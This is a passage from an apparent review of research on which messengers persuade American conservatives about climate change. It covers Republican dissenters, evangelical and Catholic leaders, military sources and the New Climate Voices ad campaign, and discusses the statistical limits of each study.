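Among people who had guessed the figure for Republicans, 68% of those told the correct figure thought the party's position was that climate change is happening, compared with 45% of those who weren't told. But donations were 60% in the group that was told and 63% in the group that wasn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Learning the figure for all Americans raised the share who thought this was the party's position by less, from 46% to 55%, and didn't increase donations either.

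The change in how participants saw the party may be partly superficial, since they had just read that about three-quarters of Republicans accept climate change. The donation result is more surprising because giving cost them nothing. Some may have distrusted the charity, though, and donating a free dollar is weak evidence of whether someone would support a carbon tax. The researchers asked about participants' own beliefs only before giving them the figure, so we can't tell whether those beliefs changed.

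For someone choosing a messenger, the result suggests that knowing other Republicans agree may not be enough to make a person act. In a follow-up study, participants expected people to consider it less appropriate for a Republican to voice concern about climate change than for a Democrat or an independent. A Republican who knows that most other Republicans privately agree may therefore still expect disapproval for speaking up.

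### The shortage of dissenters

Elected Republicans have more to lose by breaking with their party on climate. In 2010 Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, lost his party's primary after urging action on climate change, according to The Monkey Cage. Climate may not have been the main reason, because he had also voted for the 2008 bank bailout, which angered many conservatives. Other Republicans could still take his defeat as a warning.

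If the political risk of warning about climate change makes a Republican's warning credible, it also discourages most Republicans from giving one. Those who do may lose their seats in Congress, and with them some of the press attention that members get. Zhou's economic frame used Inglis's own words. When the speaker was a Republican, politically interested participants who read them were 4.1 points less supportive of government action than the control group. The paragraph didn't name Inglis, so the study didn't test his effect as a messenger. He later appeared in advertisements that other researchers studied.

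Making dissent safer would produce more warnings, but each one would be less convincing. In the earlier hypothetical example, a Republican senator warned with probability 0.30 if the risk was grave and 0.05 if it was not, so a warning raised a listener's belief that the risk was grave from 50% to 86%. Suppose that warning became safer and those probabilities rose to 0.60 and 0.30. One warning would then raise her belief only from 50% to 67%. Three warnings from senators who had reached their conclusions independently would raise it to 89%, slightly higher than a single warning did when dissent was riskier. If the senators were copying each other, the second and third warnings would add much less.

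The number of dissenters also matters because a lone dissenter gives Republicans no sign that their party has moved. If half the Republicans in Congress gave the same warning, it would no longer be surprising or very risky for the speakers, but it would be a strong in-group cue. Tesler's experiment, which concerned a shift among Republicans in Congress, is closer to that situation than to Inglis's.

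A dissenter may also lose standing as a Republican, and with it the influence that came from belonging to the party. There is little evidence for this. The Nottingham follow-up measured how people expected others to judge a Republican who spoke up, not whether Republicans stopped listening to him. Zhou found no clear evidence that participants punished the Republican speaker for taking an unexpected position, but that speaker was fictional and described in a single paragraph. Voters might be less forgiving of a real politician they have watched disagree with their party for years.

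## Evangelical and Catholic messengers

Pastors and popes hold no party office, so a Republican who shares their faith might listen to their warnings about climate change without feeling that he is siding with the Democrats. Most of the research concerns two audiences, white evangelical Protestants and American Catholics. White evangelicals, who stress personal conversion and the authority of the Bible, are the most skeptical major religious group in the United States on climate, according to a 2021 review by Veldman and colleagues. Catholics' views are closer to those of the rest of the public. A 2015 Pew survey found that 71% of American Catholics believed in climate change, but only 24% of Catholic Republicans believed that human activity was causing it, compared with 62% of Catholic Democrats.

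### Katharine Hayhoe's lecture

Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist at Texas Tech University and an evangelical Christian, later made a video for the same advertising campaign as Bob Inglis. Webb and Hayhoe (2017), in *Assessing the Influence of an Educational Presentation on Climate Change Beliefs*, surveyed 88 undergraduates at an evangelical college before and after one of Katharine Hayhoe's lectures. The second author, Doug Hayhoe, is her father.

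The students attended Houghton College in New York State. About half were conservatives and Republicans, 28% were liberals and Democrats, and 63% called themselves evangelicals, according to Skeptical Science's *Katharine Hayhoe is successfully convincing doubtful evangelicals* (2017). Hayhoe's lecture lasted 33 to 53 minutes, depending on the version. She presented the scientific evidence, explained how science differs from faith and spent about six minutes on Christian ethics. The table shows how many students moved toward greater acceptance or concern on each question.

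| Question | Students who moved |
|---|---|
| Global warming is happening | 48% |
| Humans are causing it | 39% |
| Scientists agree about it | 27% |
| How worried the student is | 52% |
| How much harm it will do | 67% |
| How high a priority it should be | 55% |

Most of the other students gave the same answers as before. The shifts are large for a single lecture, but the percentages include everyone who moved at all, so a student who became slightly more worried counts as much as one who became very worried.

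Every student heard the lecture, so there was no control group to show how answers would have changed without it. Outside events probably didn't cause the change, since national opinion doesn't shift much in an hour. A more serious problem is that students who answer the same questions before and after a lecture can easily guess what the researchers hope to see. Some may have repeated what they had just heard without believing it.

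Webb and Hayhoe had one group of students attend the lecture in person, another watch a recording, and a third watch a recording without the passages on common misconceptions. All three groups shifted by similar amounts. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 29 students, and the margin of error for a difference between two of them would be about half a standard deviation. The live lecture could therefore have been considerably more persuasive than the recording without the study detecting it.

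For *Changing Evangelical Minds on Climate Change* (2019), Hayhoe, Bloom and Webb showed a recorded lecture to students at Houghton, Dallas Baptist University and Tyndale University College in Toronto. Opinion changed most at Dallas Baptist, which had the most conservative students. The share there who thought global warming was happening rose from 51% to 87%, according to Physics World's *Evangelical source changes evangelical minds on climate* (2019). The Dallas students answered the questions again a month later, and most of the gains were still significant. That is better evidence of persuasion than answers given minutes after a lecture, but the study had no comparison group of students who hadn't seen the lecture.

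Some students saw a shorter recording without the Christian material. Their views changed about as much as those of students who saw the full lecture, except on a question about Christian responsibility. Doug Hayhoe suggested that a climate scientist who isn't known to be an evangelical might do just as well if a church or Christian college hosted the talk.

That guess is reasonable but untested, because neither study varied the speaker or the host. Every student heard Katharine Hayhoe at a Christian college, so the results don't rule out that a clear lecture would persuade students regardless of the speaker or setting. Researchers could test the guess by playing the same recording to all students, telling some that the speaker is an evangelical scientist and others that she is a secular one. They could also vary whether a campus ministry or an environmental group had invited the speaker.

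E. Calvin Beisner made two other objections in The Christian Post's *What if evangelical students heard more than one side*. He pointed out that the 2019 article never mentioned that its lead author was the speaker's father, and he argued that students who hear only one side of a debate can be expected to move toward it. Beisner also has an interest in the debate, because he founded the Cornwall Alliance, an evangelical group that disputes that warming is dangerous and that the article named as an opponent. His second objection still matters for anyone hoping to repeat these results outside a classroom, because churchgoers who hear a talk like Hayhoe's may also hear a rebuttal, for example on the radio.

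College students may also be easier to persuade than their parents. Lowe and colleagues (2022) cite surveys in which younger Americans were more concerned about climate change than older ones, with an especially wide gap among conservatives and Republicans. An older congregation would probably start out more skeptical, and its members have had longer to settle into their views.

### Explaining how a leader decided

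Hayhoe presented evidence to students for nearly an hour, but most religious leaders who take a position on climate change have much less time, and their followers may wonder why they hold that position. In *Evangelizing the environment*, Djupe and Gwiasda (2010) tested whether evangelicals are more open to a leader's environmental position when they learn how the leader reached it.

In a related experiment in *Justification Not by Faith Alone*, Djupe and Calfano (2009) had a reverend and a professor make competing arguments about environmental racism, the idea that pollution falls hardest on minority communities. They varied which speaker made which argument and whether he explained his thinking. They hypothesized that people trust a leader more when he seems to have made up his mind in the way they think a person should.

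If an evangelical pastor endorses a climate bill without explaining why, a woman in his congregation may suspect that he is following a friend or a political fashion. If he says that he prayed about it for a year, read the Bible and talked to farmers in the congregation, she can judge whether he took the question seriously. But the explanation could backfire if she dislikes his method. A pastor who says that he changed his mind after reading a United Nations report might have been more persuasive if he had not mentioned it.

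The most prominent real case was Richard Cizik, the chief lobbyist for the National Association of Evangelicals, who described his change of mind on climate as a conversion. He led an effort to get well-known ministers to sign a letter supporting climate action. New America's *Climate Care* recounts that the association later forced him to resign, and that some of the ministers disowned the issue or quietly backed away from it. The immediate cause of his resignation was a 2008 radio interview in which he voiced support for same-sex civil unions, so climate wasn't the whole reason, just as it wasn't for Inglis's defeat.

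According to New America, older evangelical leaders had seen the climate campaigners as a threat to their control over the movement's politics. From 2009 on, prominent evangelicals spoke up for the skeptical side. So despite Cizik's explanation of how he decided, ordinary evangelicals were hearing fellow believers disagree, and the skeptics had the advantage of agreeing with most Republican politicians.

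### Pope Francis's encyclical

The Catholic Church has a single leader, which makes it a cleaner test case. On June 18, 2015, Pope Francis released *Laudato si'*, an encyclical, or formal letter on church teaching. In it he accepted the scientific consensus on climate change and presented action as a moral duty, particularly toward the poor. He repeated the message when he visited the United States that September.

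The most favorable evidence comes from the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication's *The Francis Effect* (2015), a study with Yale researchers that interviewed the same 905 people, including 222 Catholics, in the spring of 2015 and again in October. Belief that global warming is happening rose from 64% to 74% among Catholics and from 62% to 66% among all Americans, as reported in Quartz's *The Pope Francis effect*. Catholics made up about a quarter of the sample, so the rise among everyone else was only about 2 points.

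This comparison is useful because a hot summer or a change in the news should have affected both groups. The Catholic sample is small but probably large enough to rule out chance. If 15% of the Catholics moved toward belief and 5% moved away, for example, the margin of error for their 10-point gain would be about 6 points.

Catholics' own accounts suggest a weaker influence. In Religion News Service's *Pope moves the needle on global warming. A little* (2015), 6% said the Pope's views had influenced their own a lot, 6% some and 23% a little. Like Cohen's students, they may have underestimated the influence, but survey respondents may credit the Pope out of politeness when an interviewer has just asked about him.

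Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020), in *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States?*, also used surveys of the same people before and after the encyclical to study whether Francis influenced Catholics by changing their factual beliefs or by making them see the issue as a moral one. They found that both played a role.

Changes in behavior were harder to find. Myers, Roser-Renouf and colleagues (2017), in *Exposure to the Pope's Climate Change Message Activated Convinced Americans*, note that support for national climate policies hardly changed between spring and fall. They also tested whether people who had heard more of the Pope's message were more likely to act on their concern. Each one-unit rise in concern multiplied the odds of rewarding a climate-friendly company by buying from it by about 1.6 among people who had heard little of the message, and by about 2.6 among those who had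 heard a lot. People with little concern to begin with showed no such effect.

Myers and colleagues also argue that the Pope's message influenced easy actions, such as shopping, more than hard ones, such as contacting a government official, but the evidence for this is thin. The estimated effect of exposure was almost identical for contacting officials (0.25), punishing companies (0.25) and rewarding them (0.24). Only the last was significant at the 5% level. Few people contact officials, which makes any effect on that behavior harder to detect.

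The people who heard most about the Pope's message were also not a random group, since someone already planning to become more active might have followed the visit more closely. The researchers reduced this problem by accounting for each person's activity in the spring, but they could not remove it.

### Doubting the Pope

A second set of surveys had less hopeful results. University of Pennsylvania researchers interviewed 1,381 people in the week before the encyclical and 1,374 about two weeks after it (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Pope's encyclical did not rally broad support for climate change*). Liberals who had heard about the encyclical were more concerned about climate change than liberals who hadn't, while conservatives who had heard about it were less concerned than conservatives who hadn't. The pattern was the same among Catholics and other Americans.

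The interviewers also asked how credible Francis was on "moral obligations to address climate change." Liberal Catholics who had heard about the encyclical rated him more credible than did those who hadn't, while conservative Catholics who had heard about it rated him less credible. The researchers concluded that conservative Catholics' political identity and worldview "override their deference to religious authority."

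Prominent conservatives encouraged conservative Catholics to take that view. Jeb Bush, a Catholic then running for the Republican presidential nomination, said that he didn't get his economic policy from the Pope. Rick Santorum, another Catholic candidate, suggested that the church leave science to scientists. Both men gave Catholics a way to dismiss Francis on climate without questioning his authority on faith. Rush Limbaugh went further and portrayed the Pope's criticism of capitalism as Marxism.

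The comparison is limited because people with strong opinions follow the news more closely, so those who were already polarized may have been more likely to hear about the encyclical. Only 29% of those interviewed afterward had heard of it. The differences were also small, with standardized coefficients of about 0.1.

The researchers checked this by reinterviewing 602 people from the first round, of whom 175 had learned about the encyclical between the two interviews and 270 remained unaware of it. Those who learned about it did not become significantly more polarized on climate change itself, but conservatives again lowered their rating of the Pope's credibility on the subject. These surveys therefore provide much stronger evidence that the encyclical changed some people's opinion of the Pope than that it made conservatives more skeptical about climate change.

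People can lose trust in a speaker after an unwelcome message for reasons other than party loyalty. Suppose a conservative Catholic thinks there is a 10% chance that climate change is a grave danger and a 70% chance that the Pope is reliable on the subject. She assumes that a reliable pope would have a 90% chance of issuing a warning if the danger were grave and a 10% chance if it were not, while an unreliable pope would have a 60% chance either way. When she hears the warning, she should raise her estimate of the danger to about 26% and lower her confidence in the Pope to about 41%. A liberal Catholic who starts with the same confidence in the Pope but an 80% estimate of the danger should raise her estimate of the danger to about 93% and her confidence in the Pope to about 74%.

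The two Catholics use the same reasoning but end up trusting the Pope to very different degrees. The example also implies that the conservative should become more worried, but the Pennsylvania surveys found no sign of that. Either the effect was too small to detect in 175 people, or conservatives resolved the conflict entirely by trusting the Pope less. The second possibility fits the loyalty explanation of party cues better, because it protects the belief that matters to the group.

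A later analysis, led by Asheley Landrum, of the center's surveys from before and after the encyclical found no direct effect on people's beliefs. The encyclical's influence depended on how credible people found Francis, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2017), and liberals found him more credible than conservatives did. But people may have called Francis credible because they already agreed with him.

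The damage to Pope Francis's standing was also limited. The question covered only his credibility on climate, and a Catholic who rated him lower on that could still follow him on everything else. Myers and colleagues report that Americans as a whole liked and trusted the Pope more in the fall of 2015 than they had in the spring. In the reinterviews, conservative Catholics also seemed less willing than other conservatives to lower their opinion of him, so shared faith may have protected his reputation more than it helped his message persuade them.

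The two sets of surveys partly disagree because they covered different periods. The Pennsylvania interviews ended on July 2, when Republican politicians and conservative commentators were still attacking the encyclical. The George Mason survey took place after Francis had toured the country to large crowds and mostly friendly coverage. The analyses also addressed different questions. Average belief among Catholics could have risen because liberals and moderates became more certain, while conservatives kept their views and trusted the Pope a little less.

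Pacific Standard's *The Lasting Effects of Pope Francis’ Climate Change Edict* describes a survey experiment whose results did not depend on who chose to follow the news. In May 2016, Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues recruited 1,212 American adults online. Half saw a photograph of Pope Francis and answered a question about his views before giving their own. People who saw the Pope first were more likely to call climate change a moral issue, particularly if they were Republicans. Democrats who saw him first also felt more personally responsible for causing climate change and for reducing it.

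The effects were stronger among people who already knew more about the Pope's position. This suggests that the photograph reminded them of something they had already heard, much as Zaller's model predicts for recent considerations. About 44% of the sample knew nothing about his position, nearly a year after the encyclical. The experiment shows that a reminder of the Pope can change how people think about climate change for a few minutes. It doesn't show how much the encyclical changed their views in 2015, or that Republicans who came to see climate change as a moral issue also accepted the science or wanted the government to act.

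*Polarized U.S. publics, Pope Francis, and climate change* (Landrum and Vasquez, 2020) reviewed the published studies and public data from the period and found strong evidence that Americans responded to the Pope differently depending on their politics. The hope in 2015 was that a "Francis effect" would make conservatives, especially conservative Catholics, more concerned about climate change. The George Mason figures show gains among Catholics as a group, but they don't show that conservative Catholics were responsible for them.

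### What people heard in church

Most Catholics learned about the encyclical from the news rather than from a priest. By October 2015, 56% of American Catholics had heard of the Pope's views through the media, while 18% had heard them discussed in church at least a little, according to Religion News Service. In a July 2015 survey, about 40% of Catholics had heard of the encyclical itself, and 23% of those had heard about it at Mass, or about 9% of all Catholics. In a later survey by a Catholic research center, reported by The Catholic Herald, only a third of US Catholics said they had heard of *Laudato si'*.

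Conservative Catholics who rejected the Pope's message had therefore mostly heard it through political news stories, which often included a Republican's reply. They might have reacted differently if they had heard it from their own priest. A better test would have priests in randomly chosen parishes preach on the encyclical for several weeks, then compare their parishioners with those of the other parishes.

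Other clergy are often silent about climate too. *Most Christian American religious leaders silently believe in climate change* (Syropoulos and Sparkman, 2025) used a national survey of 1,600 religious leaders, most of them Christian. Nearly 90% believed that humans contribute to climate change at least somewhat. About half had never discussed it with their congregations, and another quarter had mentioned it only once or twice, according to ASU News' *Majority of American religious leaders silently believe in climate change* (2025).

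The researchers also asked nearly 1,000 Christian churchgoers to estimate how many religious leaders believed in human-caused climate change. They underestimated the share by 39% to 45%, guessing that only about half of the leaders did. Sparkman said in Boston College's *Climate silence* that this misperception leaves churchgoers hesitant even to raise the subject with one another.

The size of this mistake depends on what counts as believing. The 90% combines the 60% of leaders who think humans play a major role with the 30% who think humans play only a minor one. A churchgoer who took "human-caused" to mean mainly caused by humans, and guessed about half, was not far off. The sources also give different dates for the survey of leaders. Syropoulos and Sparkman date it to 2023 and 2024 in an article for general readers, but ICPSR, the archive that distributes the data, dates it to 2019 and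 2020 in *Climate change beliefs among Christian religious leaders and their congregations* (2025). If the archive is right, some leaders may have changed their minds or started speaking up before the churchgoers made their guesses.

Syropoulos and Sparkman then told churchgoers how common the belief was among religious leaders. They write that churchgoers who learned this reported taking steps to reduce the effects of climate change, and they conclude that the information can help congregations start talking about the subject. These are self-reports, and people who have just read that most clergy accept climate change may want to sound responsible. Pompeo and Serdarevic's similar correction about Republicans did not increase donations.

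The national figure may also mean little to someone whose own pastor disagrees with the 90%. The survey covered liberal, moderate and conservative churches, so an evangelical can easily assume that the 90% are mostly clergy from other kinds of churches. Her own pastor would settle the question by telling her he agrees with them, but he may have good reason to keep quiet if much of his congregation votes Republican and could move to another church.

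Shared faith worked best for Hayhoe, who spoke to a captive audience of students at a Christian college, where no one contradicted her. Party loyalty was strongest when people heard the Pope's message as national news and Catholic Republicans explained why it didn't bind other Catholics. A pastor who raises the subject on Sunday would be somewhere between the two. The pastor would have a more trusting audience than a news story has, but less time than Hayhoe had, and the congregation would hear from politicians for the rest of the week.

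## Military messengers and direct comparisons of sources

Researchers had several reasons to think conservatives would listen to military officers who warned about climate change. Americans, and especially conservatives, trusted the military more than most institutions. Officers had a reputation for staying out of party politics. Planning for threats is also their job, so a general who warns about floods and droughts is talking about his own work.

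Motta, Ralston and Spindel (2021), in *A call to arms for climate change*, give examples of what that work involves. The naval base at Norfolk, Virginia, flooded ten times a year as of 2017 and could flood 280 times a year by 2050. In March 2019, floodwater partly covered the only runway at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, home of the command that coordinates US nuclear forces.

Motta and colleagues add that a climate warning from a soldier may be more credible because the military's conservative reputation makes it surprising. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that officers stand outside politics. If listeners see a general as neutral, both parties should respond to him, as with Anthony Fauci early in the pandemic. If they see him as a conservative, then although he doesn't have to win a primary, he is more like a Republican who breaks with his party.

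### One message from four sources

*The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications* (Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland, 2019) compared officers with other messengers in July 2018, using 1,850 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Everyone read a short appeal for renewable energy and lower emissions. One version said climate change threatened national security by causing migration and conflicts over land and water. The other stressed coastal flooding, droughts and wildfires.

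Each version attributed the appeal to military leaders, climate scientists, Republican leaders in Congress, Democratic leaders in Congress or, as a baseline, "some groups." That made ten groups of about 185 people. The table shows how much naming a source changed people's rating of the threat to national security, on a scale of 1 to 5. Asterisks mark results that are significant at the 5% level (two-sided).

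| Source | Security message: Republicans | Security message: Democrats | Environmental message: Republicans | Environmental message: Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military leaders | +0.47* | +0.28 | +0.13 | +0.57* |
| Republican leaders | +0.22 | −0.15 | +0.18 | +0.21 |
| Democratic leaders | +0.19 | −0.21 | −0.21 | +0.19 |
| Climate scientists | +0.12 | +0.19 | +0.09 | +0.06 |

Military leaders raised Republicans' average rating on the security question by about half a point, from a low 2.1, but only with the security message. They had no significant effect on whether Republicans thought climate change was happening, that scientists agreed about it or that it threatened the environment. Support for renewable energy laws didn't change either. Military leaders had their largest effect on the security question among Democrats who read the environmental message, so the experiment doesn't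 suggest that they have a special advantage with skeptics.

Republican leaders seemed to influence Republicans on other questions. When they gave the environmental message, Republicans' agreement that there is a scientific consensus rose by 0.60 on a seven-point scale. When they gave the security message, Republicans' belief that politics drives climate research fell by 0.96. When Democratic leaders gave the environmental message, Republicans became more inclined to call climate change a hoax (+0.60) and to call climate research political (+0.59).

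Some results are hard to explain. The security message from military leaders made Republicans less likely to call climate change a hoax (−0.61), but the environmental message from military leaders made Republicans more likely to do so (+0.54). The security message from Democratic leaders made Republicans less suspicious of political motives (−0.50), although The Conversation's *Climate scientists may not be the best communicators of climate threats* reports the reverse.

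Many of these differences could be noise. The researchers marked a result as significant if its one-tailed p-value was below 0.10 in either direction, so about one estimate in five would be marked by chance. Of the 56 estimates for Republicans, 14 are marked, and we should expect about 11 even if naming a source had no effect. Ten are marked for Democrats, whose answers were already near the top of most scales. Only two of the Republican estimates pass the two-sided 5% test, and chance alone would produce about three.

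The direct comparison between sources is weaker still. Military leaders raised Republicans' rating of the security threat by 0.25 more than Republican leaders did and 0.35 more than scientists did. Both differences are smaller than the margin of error, which is around 0.45 with about 57 Republicans in each group.

Bolsen and colleagues also found that the security message was less effective when it came from climate scientists. Across the whole sample, naming scientists lowered belief that climate change is happening by 0.41 on the seven-point scale. The drop was only 0.17 among Democrats and 0.32 among Republicans, and neither was significant. The paper doesn't report separate results for the roughly 475 independents, but if every experimental group had the same mix of parties, their belief would have fallen by about 0.9. That is a large effect for a change of a few words, and the estimate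 compares two groups of fewer than 50 independents each. The same calculation suggests that military leaders had little effect on how independents rated the security threat, with either message.

Everyone in the study read some version of the appeal. The study can therefore show that attributing the appeal to "military leaders" worked better than attributing it to "some groups" on a particular question, but not that the military leaders' appeal worked better than no appeal.

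### A soldier's article

Motta and colleagues avoided that problem by including a group that read about the history of baseball. In May 2019 they gave each of 1,702 Americans one of five short articles. Two were by a climate scientist writing in *Scientific American*, and two were by a soldier with ten years in the Army writing in *The Military Times*. Each author wrote one article about damage to the environment and American cities, and one about national security.

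The researchers chose an ordinary soldier partly because the parties have used retired senior officers as spokespeople, which might make a general's motives look political. They had also surveyed current and former service members that January, and nearly two-thirds expected climate change to cause military conflict over food and water, while more than three-quarters expected it to damage US bases. The soldier in the article was fictional, but The Conversation's *Veterans are concerned about climate change and that matters* describes real veterans with similar worries. The experiment's participants didn't see the survey results, so we don't know whether learning that many soldiers are worried would change anyone's mind.

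The soldier's security article did best among conservatives. The researchers' model estimates that 38% of the strongest conservatives who read it believed humans were causing climate change, compared with 16% of those who read about baseball. It also estimates that 31% considered climate change very or extremely dangerous, compared with 19%. The paper emphasizes these comparisons, but we can also estimate the results for the other articles from its published coefficients.

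| Article | Strongest conservatives who believe humans are the cause | Strongest conservatives who see great danger |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 16% | 19% |
| Scientist on the environment | 32% | 23% |
| Scientist on security | 37% | 27% |
| Soldier on the environment | 31% | 19% |
| Soldier on security | 38% | 31% |

The scientist's security article raised belief in human causes almost exactly as much as the soldier's did. Most of the gain apparently came from reading any article about climate change, with perhaps a little more from the security argument and almost nothing from having a soldier make it. On danger, the soldier did slightly better than the scientist when writing about security and slightly worse when writing about the environment. This fits the idea that a messenger needs to stick to his own subject, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

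The strongest liberals moved slightly the other way. By the same calculation, 85% of those who read the soldier's security article saw great danger, compared with 91% of those who read about baseball, though this difference could also be due to chance.

None of the articles changed conservatives' support for climate policies such as limits on power plant emissions. Motta and colleagues suggest this may be because the articles didn't propose any policy.

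### Security arguments without an officer

If the security argument contributes to the effect, it should also work without a military messenger. McCright, Charters and colleagues tested this in *Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames* (2016), using 1,591 Mechanical Turk workers in early 2014. A control group read a brief article saying that scientists, policymakers and others were urging the country to cut emissions. The other articles each added about 300 words on how cuts would help the economy, national security or public health, or fulfill the Christian duty to care for God's creation. Half of all the articles ended with a 142-word passage denying the problem.

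The security argument strengthened belief that cutting emissions would help national security, by 1.0 point on a seven-point scale, or by 0.7 points when the denial followed it. Results were similar among people from military families. But the argument had no significant effect on belief in climate change, trust in the science, awareness of its consequences or support for cutting emissions. People evidently learned the connection between climate policy and security without changing their minds about the climate. Military leaders had a similar effect on Republicans in Bolsen and colleagues' experiment, where the clearest change was on the question about security.

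The other arguments did little better. Belief that cutting emissions would help the economy rose 1.2 points among people who read the economic argument, which was the only one that also increased support for cuts. The health argument had a small effect on beliefs about public health, but the effect was no longer significant when people also read the denial. The religious argument had a significant effect only among nonreligious people who also read the denial, and the researchers suspect this may be an accident of their sample.

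The denial passage was less than half as long as the arguments but lowered all four general measures. Belief in climate change fell by about 0.6 points among extremely conservative people and hardly at all among extremely liberal ones. An officer who warns conservatives about the climate will usually compete with messages like this, but neither military experiment included them.

The security argument can also anger people. In a 2012 experiment that Bolsen and colleagues cite, participants read a news article and clicked on the sentences that made them angry. People who doubted or dismissed climate change clicked on more sentences in an article about national security than in one about the environment or public health. One of the sentences they clicked most often was about a Pentagon review that considered global warming a key issue for national security.

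The 2012 researchers thought these readers may have resented seeing national security, which they valued, used to promote a cause they rejected. They also suggested that a messenger who suited the subject might get a better reaction, and this suggestion helped prompt Bolsen and colleagues' study. The anger over the Pentagon sentence suggests that mentioning the military in a news article isn't enough to get one. But the experiment measured how people felt about sentences, so it doesn't show that anyone became more skeptical.

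"National security" can also mean several things. In *Climate Change as a National Security Issue*, Gainous and Merry compared three kinds of security argument and found that the one about energy dependence had the strongest effect. The security arguments moved Republicans in the intended direction but Democrats in the opposite one. Republicans may like energy independence whatever they think about warming, so this could be another case of people accepting the argument without accepting the risk.

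### Whether both parties still trust the military

The military is still one of the most trusted institutions in the country. Of 18 institutions in polls by Marquette Law School (2026), only doctors had a higher net confidence rating. But trust in the military now depends heavily on party. The table shows the share of each group with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military. The figures for the first two years are from The Washington Times (2023), and those for the last are from Gallup (2026).

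| Year | President | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Trump | 91% | 68% | 61% |
| 2023 | Biden | 68% | 55% | 62% |
| 2026 | Trump | 88% | 61% | 42% |

The national figure does not show this change because it was 61% in both 2024 and 2026. In 2024, the parties had essentially equal confidence in the military, according to Gallup's *U.S. Confidence in Institutions Mostly Flat, but Police Up*. Two years later they were 46 points apart. The Reagan National Defense Survey uses a different question but shows the same pattern. Between 2023 and 2025, the share with high confidence rose from 48% to 67% among Republicans and fell from 47% to 33% among Democrats, according to *Americans’ Confidence in Military Lowest Since 2018* (2025).

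The original reasoning therefore only partly holds. Republicans, the main audience for these messages, trust the military about as much as they did in 2020. But the two parties no longer regard the military similarly, so an officer would probably be a poor choice for a message meant to reach everyone. Democrats responded strongly to military leaders in 2018 but may not do so again, now that fewer than half of them have much confidence in the military.

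Even Republicans' trust in the military seems to depend partly on who is president. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* concludes that Americans' confidence in institutions now varies with who holds political power. The Pentagon is probably most willing to give climate warnings under a Democratic president, when Republicans trust it less. Under a Republican president who dismisses the risk, a serving officer would have to contradict the commander in chief to give one.

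Veterans can speak more freely and have more even support across parties. Maese (2026) reports in *Majorities Across Parties Trust Veterans as Elected Leaders* that 84% of Republicans, 69% of independents and 61% of Democrats have high confidence in them. In a 2025 survey, 78% of Americans said veterans put the country ahead of their personal or partisan interests. This favors retired officers such as Ron Keys, the Air Force general whose climate video Good Morning America described, over anyone speaking for the Pentagon. But these surveys asked about veterans in general, and a retired general who warns about the climate could still lose credibility on that subject among conservatives, as Pope Francis did.

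## Conservative messengers in advertising and mail campaigns

General Keys recorded his video for New Climate Voices, a campaign that showed conservative messengers to voters through ordinary online advertising. In the experiments with military speakers, people read the message because researchers gave it to them, but a voter who sees Keys on Facebook can scroll past him, and the next post may contradict him.

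### The New Climate Voices campaign

Matthew Goldberg and colleagues tested the campaign in 2019 and published the results in 2021. The test covered two competitive congressional districts, Missouri's 2nd, near St. Louis, and Georgia's 7th, near Atlanta. According to The Journalist's Resource, they randomly assigned ZIP codes within the districts to get the ads or not. The ads ran on Facebook, YouTube and other websites from July 19 to August 20, and voters in the chosen ZIP codes received an average of about seven ads.

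Three other messengers appeared in the videos. Katharine Hayhoe had already lectured to students at evangelical colleges. Bob Inglis, a former congressman, had lost his primary after urging action on climate. Jerry Taylor, a Republican, ran the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank.

Basis Technologies, which placed the campaign's ads, used voter records and statistical models to target people who doubted climate change but weren't firm deniers. Etter-Krause (2021) explains this approach on the company's website in *How Trusted Messengers in Digital Ads Can Overcome Climate Change Skepticism*. Goldberg told Grist that people solidly on the left don't need persuading and people solidly on the right are too hard to persuade.

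The researchers surveyed 1,600 people before the campaign and a different 1,600 afterward. The second group included 540 Republicans, 418 Democrats and 502 independents, and half of the group lived in ZIP codes that got the ads. The table shows the differences in percentage points. It also shows the share who agreed without and with the ads where The Journalist's Resource gives it. The other three figures come from Etter-Krause.

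| Question | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming is happening | +7 (33% to 40%) | +6 (87% to 93%) |
| Humans are causing it | +10 (19% to 29%) | +9 (76% to 85%) |
| It is personally important | +11 | |
| Worried about it | +13 | |
| It will harm me personally | +12 | |
| It will harm future generations | +16 (25% to 41%) | |

The Journalist's Resource reports increases among Democrats on only the first two questions. The Republicans started from a low level compared with other surveys from those years, which found that well over half of Republicans thought the climate was changing. This is probably because the campaign looked for doubters, whose opinions could also shift further.

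Goldberg told the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021) that the main lesson was "that it works," but some of the results are less certain. If half of the 540 Republicans lived in ZIP codes with ads, the margin of error for a difference between the two groups is about 8 points. The 7-point difference in belief that warming is happening could be due to chance, but the 16-point difference on harm to future generations almost certainly isn't.

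Assigning ZIP codes instead of individuals adds some uncertainty, because neighbors tend to have similar opinions. If there were ten Republican respondents per ZIP code, and differences between ZIP codes accounted for 5% of the variation in their answers, the margin of error would be about 20% wider.

Published accounts also differ on what the researchers compared. The Journalist's Resource describes a comparison of people in the two kinds of ZIP code after the campaign, Grist describes a comparison of Republicans' answers before and after it, and Etter-Krause describes a measure that uses both comparisons. Using both would correct for differences between the ZIP codes that already existed in July, but it would add the first survey's sampling error. If that survey included as many Republicans as the second, the margin of error would rise to about 11 points, and only the 16-point result would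 clearly exceed it.

Democrats moved almost as much as Republicans on human causes, which is also puzzling because the campaign was aimed at doubtful conservatives and three-quarters of Democrats already agreed. Democrats may have seen the ads and learned something from them. But the ZIP codes that got the ads might also have contained more people of both parties who accepted the science, in which case the ads had less effect on Republicans than the results suggest.

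Several of those involved had an interest in a good result. The researchers helped develop the videos, and Basis sells political advertising. Scimex's *Clue Republicans in on climate change with the carrot, not stick* lists the public relations firm Fenton Communications among the study's funders, and Fenton was also on the team that tested the videos. Random assignment limits how much these interests could bias the comparison, but a second trial by people with no stake in the campaign would be more useful than further analysis of this one.

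### Four speakers with different arguments

The trial can't show which messenger worked, because each one made a different argument. Partnership for Responsible Growth's *Conservatives Speak on Climate* lists six videos. Keys talked about threats to national security, while Inglis and Taylor explained why they had stopped being skeptics. Hayhoe appeared in three, one about her faith, one about how humans are changing the climate, and one answering the objection that the climate has changed before.

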